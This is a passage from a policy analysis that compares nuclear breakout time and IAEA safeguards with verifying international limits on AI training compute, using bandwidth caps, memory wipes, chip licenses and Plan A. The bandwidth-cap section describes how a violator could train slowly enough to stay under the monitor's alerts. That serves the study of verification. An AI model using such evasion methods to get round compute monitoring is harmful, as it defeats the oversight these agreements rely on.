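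Uranium enrichment plants are easier to check than reprocessing plants in one respect. Since 1995, inspectors have wiped surfaces inside enrichment plants and analyzed the particles for signs of highly enriched uranium. Marvin Miller, a nuclear safeguards specialist quoted by Cochran, thought this had dramatically improved detection at declared plants. The method wouldn't reveal a plant that secretly made extra low-enriched uranium, which a state could then enrich further elsewhere. Iraq's secret program, which became known after the 1991 Gulf War, led governments to give the IAEA more power to look for undeclared sites.

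### The Iran deal

The clearest attempt to write a breakout time into an agreement was the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. American officials estimated that Iran then needed two or three months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They wanted to raise that time to at least a year and keep it there for ten years.

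The deal did this mainly by limiting centrifuges, enrichment levels and stockpiles. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. For 15 years, it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level (about 200 kilograms of uranium). Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. It also agreed not to reprocess used fuel and to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

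A rough calculation with the SWU formula shows how these limits amounted to a year. Analysts usually credit each of those centrifuges with about 0.9 SWU a year, for a total of about 4,550. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU, or 14 months at that rate. The permitted stock already represented about 950 SWU of work, which brings the time down to just under 12 months. With several tonnes of enriched uranium to start from, the same centrifuges would have needed less than four months.

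The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%. In 2024, the US secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, more than ten significant quantities, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. American aircraft joined the attack nine days later. Iran then restricted inspections, and in September the United Nations restored the sanctions it had lifted under the deal. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. The earlier breakout estimates no longer apply, because breakout time now depends on how much of the uranium and how many centrifuges survived.

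The IAEA reported Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium every few months, and Iran announced many of the steps itself. Governments had years of warning and still couldn't agree on a way to stop the buildup short of force. A one-year breakout time therefore helps other governments only if they can agree on a response.

### Comparing the two cases

The table sets the nuclear figures beside the AI cases from earlier sections.

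| Feature | Nuclear plants | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian capacity | A million SWU a year makes one significant quantity from natural uranium in 2 days | Half of a leading US firm's fleet completes 10^27 FLOP in 14 days |
| Head start | Uranium at 4% has about three-quarters of the work done | A good base model may save half of the run |
| Gap in the accounts | 1% of 8 tonnes of plutonium is ten significant quantities | 6% of OpenAI's fleet could do about three runs of 10^27 FLOP a year |
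| Time for inspectors | Detection goals of 1 month to 1 year | Runs of 7 hours to 278 days |

#### Plant and serving fleet

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with enrichment but points out that chips carry out the process and are not the material it changes. Chips are therefore more like centrifuges than uranium. An agreement that limits chips limits how fast the work can be done, as the Iran deal did by limiting centrifuges.

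Converting a serving fleet probably takes less physical work than converting a centrifuge plant, at least where the site already has a back-end network. But a training run needs thousands of chips to keep working together, while an enrichment plant can still make some product with part of its equipment shut down.

#### Enriched stock and existing model

A violator who starts with low-enriched uranium or a trained base model has part of the work already done. The Iran deal capped the uranium stock for this reason, and the MIRI draft sets a lower ceiling on further training of older models for a similar reason. The nuclear head start is larger. It is also much better understood, because anyone can calculate it from the formula for enrichment work, while the estimate for AI depends on how much of a frontier run is reinforcement learning.

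Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium uses up about 750 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%. Training from a base model doesn't use it up, so a party can start any number of runs from the same one. Governments could remove Iran's uranium by shipping it abroad, but they couldn't remove a model whose weights were already public.

#### Measurement error and unaccounted compute

An audit of a large AI company would have the same weakness as plutonium accounting at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. An error that is a small percentage of the total can still hide enough plutonium or computing power for a violation, and the amount it can hide grows with the size of the plant or company. At a site with only 1,000 chips, inspectors could miss 6% of them and still rule out any significant training run.

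The comparison is less discouraging for the chips themselves. Inspectors can count them one by one, as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor, so an inventory could be nearly exact. The 6% error comes from measuring how operators use the chips' time, which is harder. Unlike plutonium, an hour of computing leaves nothing to weigh afterward, so inspectors who arrive late have to rely on records and on the trained model, if they can find it.

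#### Inspection interval and run length

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over an accounting period. These correspond fairly closely to openly converting half a fleet and secretly diverting 1% of it. The defense against abrupt diversion is frequent checks, and against protracted diversion it is careful accounting over a long period.

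If inspectors applied the IAEA's principle to AI, they would set the interval between visits according to how long the shortest plausible breach would take. Monthly visits would be too infrequent for an American firm with a three-week breakout time, and any schedule of visits would be too slow for a seven-hour run at the legal limit.

### Where the parallel fails

#### No fixed finishing line

Nuclear inspectors can plan around 25 kilograms of U-235. Some specialists dispute that figure, and Cochran cites an earlier argument that it should be about one-eighth as large, but everyone agrees that physics sets some minimum for a bomb. Nobody knows the equivalent minimum for a superintelligence, and the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a legal choice.

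The training requirement in AI also falls over time. The IAEA still uses the main significant quantities that advisers recommended in 1977. If the uranium requirement had fallen threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes training requirements do, 25 kilograms would have become less than 3 within two years. Over the Iran deal's ten years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000. To guarantee a one-year breakout time for a decade, governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on chips or combine it with strict limits on research.

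#### Copies

A state that makes weapon-grade uranium has to store it somewhere, and an enemy may be able to seize or destroy it. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a monitoring system detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning." Late detection of diverted uranium is bad too, but governments may still have weeks to respond before the state turns it into a weapon.

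#### Physical traces

Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long after the work has stopped. Running AI chips leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors can't tell from looking at a server hall whether its chips trained a model last month or answered customers' questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chips are also harder than nuclear material to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive.

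A government has a far better chance of finding the building that houses a secret frontier run than a small centrifuge plant, because large AI sites use much more power while they are running. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly one bomb annually, would probably use less than 100 kilowatts. Completing a 10^27 FLOP run in a year takes about 79,000 H100-equivalents, which need around 110 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much.

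#### The size of the civilian fleet

The Iran deal left Iran with the capacity to produce about one significant quantity a year. At the rate of work used in the breakout table, and before any losses, the chips now in China could complete about 44 training runs of 10^27 FLOP each per year, and those in the United States about 330. To match the deal's one-year breakout time, China would have to give up 98% of its chips and the United States more than 99%.

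Large commercial enrichment plants have just as much spare capacity. Worldwide, they can do roughly 60 million SWU a year, enough to produce about 11,000 significant quantities from natural uranium. Germany and the Netherlands each have plants of several million SWU, and few governments worry about their breakout times. Wood and colleagues observed that the weakness of safeguards at centrifuge plants went largely unnoticed while only nuclear-armed states and their close allies had the technology, and became an urgent problem when other countries acquired it.

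The United States and China have the largest fleets of AI chips, and an agreement would exist mainly to restrain those two countries. Each would probably be more alarmed by the other's spare capacity than it is by an enrichment plant in the Netherlands.

### The argument over nuclear lessons

Supporters of the analogy mostly want to borrow the nuclear system's methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI rules that require binding commitments and inspections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, cost a great deal, come from concentrated supply chains and can be counted. The paper gives equal weight to the limits of the comparison, and cites a study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption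 and genetic engineering that found none of them to be a perfect model for AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections to an AI version of the IAEA: that governments don't agree about the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed. It disputes the third, saying that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful. It also points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, so an AI agency could start small too.

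That history is encouraging for an agency with decades to develop, but less so for one that must detect a three-week breakout. The objection about software is weaker if inspectors monitor chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlling computing hardware as a response to the difficulty of checking software directly. The disagreement among governments is harder to answer.

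*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It argues that the IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas an AI agency modelled on it would have no equivalent way to measure a model's capabilities. The criticism is right about capabilities, since inspectors cannot determine them by examining a chip. It matters less for a rule that limits training compute, but such a rule is useful only while compute remains a reasonable guide to capability.

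Daley accepts the nuclear analogy for methods but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance may have no such reason for restraint.

Daley also warns against treating verification as a purely technical question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An argument over whether an AI audit may miss 2% or 6% could become political in the same way, with opponents of an agreement citing every remaining gap as proof that it can't be verified.

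Better monitoring can also reveal more secrets, so it doesn't necessarily settle such an argument. Instruments precise enough to detect a forbidden run might also let a rival learn how a laboratory trains its models, so the inspected country may allow less access. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because owners of centrifuge plants have long worried that visitors would learn how the machines work.

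In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements, including non-nuclear ones. Countries in two-party agreements inspected each other 95% of the time. Agreements with many members used an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases, and these institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

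They see three problems in applying this record to AI. First, AI is harder to classify than a chemical weapon such as sarin, which they describe as having no civilian use. Uranium enrichment is a better comparison, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Second, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an agency would struggle to hire people who could recognize a well-disguised training run. Third, inspection rules for chemical weapons have lasted since 1997, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

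Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose monitoring computing continuously and starting inspections automatically when the data look wrong. Under older treaties, a member usually had to accuse another before a special inspection could start, and members tended not to accuse a suspect with a powerful protector. In an AI agreement, the most important suspects would be the great powers.

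## Measures that would lengthen the breakout time

A measure can lengthen breakout time by reducing the number of chips a violator can use (N) or the efficiency of the run (e), or by increasing the conversion delay. The cheapest measures reduce efficiency, but a state that expelled its inspectors could undo most of them within days.

### Removing the back-end network and capping bandwidth

Removing the back-end network may add little to the breakout time by itself, because a site with large racks might be able to train over its front-end links. Governments would also have to cap the remaining links at a rate high enough for requests and answers but too low for exchanging gradients.

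Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set", a small group of tightly linked chips that the owner can't easily connect to others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype had two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. They fine-tuned two small language models on it, then used already trained models to generate text, images and video.

Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the nodes. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a cap of 1 megabyte per second, with a further alert if more than 2 gigabytes crossed the link in an hour.

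They also tried to evade the limits with DiLoCo, exchanging updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A violator could stay within both limits by sending the same 100 gigabytes steadily over 50 hours, compared with probably less than two hours for the conventional run.

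Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the prototype's limits. Its software ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. It sampled only every 15 seconds and didn't monitor every channel. The tests used four older GPUs running small models, which don't represent a production cluster well, and left out ordinary research experiments and non-AI work such as weather simulation.

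Bandwidth caps in general have other limits. Loading a model exceeds the cap, so inspectors would need to make an exception or check the weights on a trusted server first. Inspectors can't use a cap to tell which model is running, and a cap doesn't prevent training inside a single capped unit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning (RL), future low-communication training, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights.

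A real cap would probably have to be looser than the prototype's. A rack of 72 GPUs generating text at full speed needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, so the limit might be nearer 10 megabytes per second. The table gives estimates of how much a cap would slow training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. They assume that each rack holds one copy of the model, that a step takes 10 seconds, and that the chips are idle during each exchange.

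| Training method | Slowdown at 1 MB/s per rack | Slowdown at 10 MB/s per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, exchanging at every step | 134,000 times | 13,400 times |
| DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | 270 times | 28 times |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 62 times | 7 times |
| The same compression, every 500 steps | 5 times | 1.4 times |

The cap divides e by these factors. With a sevenfold slowdown, the leading American firm's 14-day run would take 14 weeks. The bottom row is probably too favorable to the violator. Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works with such rare exchanges. The firm would also have more than 10,000 racks, while Covenant-72B had at most 20 groups. Still, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's expectation that a reasonable cap would slow training about 100-fold seems to hold only for older methods.

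RL would also be slower, unless the developer changed only a small part of the model. At 10 megabytes per second, a full set of new weights would take 19 hours to reach each rack.

The software needs only a couple of person-weeks of engineering. The main burden would fall on operators that spread one model over many servers, as DeepSeek does. They would have to fit each model and its cache into a single capped unit, and an eight-GPU H100 server is too small for the largest models.

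### Wiping memory

Under a cap, a rack could still train alone for weeks and then send out a compressed summary of the resulting changes to the model. Regular memory wipes would limit how much training progress it could accumulate.

In Amodo Design's method, the operator fills the memory with data calculated from a number that the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the new data, overwriting whatever was there. The operator has to wipe all the devices at once, because otherwise it could move data from one to another.

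Amodo first tried wiping memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes. From tests on an H200 server, it estimates that wiping a GB200 tray (one server in a rack) would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them. The test disk averaged only about 4% of its advertised write speed. Amodo expects less than a gigabyte to remain unwiped.

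A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the time a rack could spend serving customers. A wipe that included the disks could hardly be done daily, so operators would need to keep the disks outside the racks, a setup Amodo has yet to design. With a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a rack could send out or take in at most 864 gigabytes between daily wipes, but conventional training of a DeepSeek-sized model needs about 11 terabytes of weights, gradients and optimizer data. Wipes should therefore reduce e well below the figures in the table, but nobody has measured by how much.

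### Controls built into the chips

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed operating licenses for AI chips. A security module would stop the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses similar licenses, along with chips that report their location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a separate processor, housed in a secure enclosure, that could count the FLOP of a job running on several accelerators.

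Current chips provide some of the groundwork. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, they can already prove that they are genuine and, in a protected mode, show what code they are running.

An expired license reduces N to zero, so the important choice is how long each license lasts. If the issuer noticed the conversion and refused to renew, a weekly license would run out by the time training began, but a monthly license could outlast the leading American firm's three-week breakout.

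Rival governments would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their example, the extra cost rises from 5% to 10%.

Inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of detecting at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. If 10,000 chips were compromised, which would still be too few for a frontier run within a year, the chance would be above 99.99%. Both figures assume that the tests would recognize the flaw.

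Chips sold before the controls existed are a bigger problem because they could remain in use for years. Aarne and Petrie say governments would have to register and manage them separately.

### Reducing the number of usable chips

Inference-only hardware reduces N permanently. If half the chips in the leading American firm's conversion couldn't be used for training, the run would take 28 days instead of 14. But replacing that many chips would take years, and chips with a built-in model would tie customers to that model. Retrofitting existing chips with a kit that made them inference-only would be quicker. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, includes such kits among the devices engineers should develop.

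Moving chips to monitored sites would reduce the number available for a secret run, but not the number a state could convert openly. The move would also interrupt service, perhaps for months at a large site.

Shutting capacity down affects both kinds of violation. To extend the leading American firm's breakout time from three weeks to a year, its government would have to shut down about 2.4 million of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents the firm would otherwise convert. Those 2.4 million cost about $75 billion at the MIRI draft's price for H100s. If the firm could still buy chips, destroying the old ones would gain little time, because chipmakers probably sold around 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could replace 2.4 million in under a month.

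### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country would declare its chips and move them to monitored "whitesites" that the other side's auditors could visit. Factories would ship new chips only to these sites. The aim is for each side to know where at least 98.5% of the other's chips are.

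Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told 80,000 Hours that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that after that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives 0.5% of the world's compute as its median estimate of what a well-run secret Chinese project could divert. Today that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over five months at one well-connected site. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. Kokotajlo argues that if so few chips could produce a superintelligence within two years, then without a deal the companies could do it in months with their much larger fleets.

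Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing, partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the scenario's chip stock grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. With 100 times as many chips, the leading American firm's 14-day run would in theory take 3.4 hours. Re-execution checks, which take one to three days, would then be too slow.

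#### Computers within the rival's reach

Plan A tries to offset this growth by making new data centers easy for the other side to eliminate. The United States would build them in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build them in Canada. New chips would also need codes from the rival country at regular intervals to keep working.

If the deal collapsed, each country could withhold its codes or seize the other's sites, and the departing staff would destroy the chips. Both would be left with smaller reserves, roughly in proportion to what they had before the deal. Defection would reduce N to the size of the reserve. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

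It isn't clear that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Forethought points out that in Plan A, fear of retaliation would discourage the government that is supposed to punish a violation, since it would lose its own data centers too. China would have another reason to hesitate, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

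Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centers is meant to be very damaging, so that governments would do it only to prevent something worse, and not over a trade dispute. Kokotajlo concedes that one country might call the other's bluff, but thinks the world would still be better off after several years of slower development. That is a reasonable defense of the deal as a whole, but it doesn't make the threat more credible.

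Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers after a violation without waiting for human approval. These systems would need far better evidence than a power meter provides, because meters would often raise false alarms.

A critical review of *AI 2040* raises the same problem of evidence. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. The reviewer adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might trigger the destruction just to weaken its rival, and that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation.

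In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries. Kokotajlo thinks that if Canada and Mongolia refused, other countries would volunteer, because hosting the data centers would give them influence over AI.

Forethought's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Either approach shortens breakout time. In Plan A's early years, the number of chips grows about fivefold a year, while algorithms improve threefold a year at the rate cited in the MIRI draft. Starting with a freeze seems safer for breakout time, because governments could allow more chips later but would be reluctant to destroy chips they had paid for.

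### When a state leaves openly

A state that openly leaves an agreement can remove software caps and stop memory wipes on the first day. Other governments know at once, so better detection doesn't help them. They have only as long to respond as the remaining physical work takes, plus any delay they can impose.

The table returns to the cases in which the United States or China openly converts half its chips to a run of 10^27 FLOP.

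| Measure already in place | Time to undo it | US breakout time | Chinese breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Software caps or memory wipes | Minutes to days | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Chips switched off but left in place | Days to 2 weeks | 5–7 weeks | 10–12 weeks |
| Back-end networks removed | 2–12 months | 3–13 months | 4–14 months |
| 90% of chips destroyed | Until new chips arrive | 12 weeks | 15 months |
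| Chip licenses | Until someone defeats the locks | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures for removed networks assume that the state waits until every site is fully retrofitted before it starts training. For the United States, this would mean rewiring the equivalent of 130 sites with 100,000 chips each, which would take 26,000 technicians at 200 per site. A government that wanted to move quickly would start training at sites whose front-end links were already good enough, so inspectors would have to remove or replace those links too.

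Military attack is the most extreme response. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models strikes on data centers and chip factories and finds that they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the model, attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years.

In the model, bombing data centers alone caused little delay, even when it destroyed 90% of a country's compute, because so many new chips were arriving. Striking chip factories had nearly ten times the peak effect, but mainly when done early, before the country had installed the chips it needed. A combined attack would have to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. The attacked country could then cancel out most of the delay by giving 90% of its surviving compute to its leading developer.

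These delays are still long compared with a five-week breakout, but the attack would have to come before the state finished training and copied the model. Governments would have only weeks to agree on a step that could start a nuclear war.

### Whether a long breakout time can last

To keep a one-year breakout time, a country would have to cut its usable chips as fast as algorithms improved. If it started with 79,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete 10^27 FLOP in a year, and algorithms improved threefold annually, it would have to cut to 16 in less than eight years. Sixteen is the MIRI draft's threshold for registering a cluster. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same cut would take 21 years.

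Bandwidth caps would also become less effective as low-communication training methods improved. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, countries that don't trust each other can't make a verifiable deal. Plan A is therefore meant only to give people a decade or two to make AI safe. Even that may be optimistic, since *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years.

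Plan A's openness about research would help secret projects keep up. The same article estimates that these projects could use 38% of all progress in AI capabilities if companies published their methods, but only 7% if researchers worked in strict isolation. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that sudden breakthroughs that need little compute have been rare. But the article also estimates that isolation would leave governments and the public with almost none of the information they need for safety decisions, compared with about 90% under full openness.
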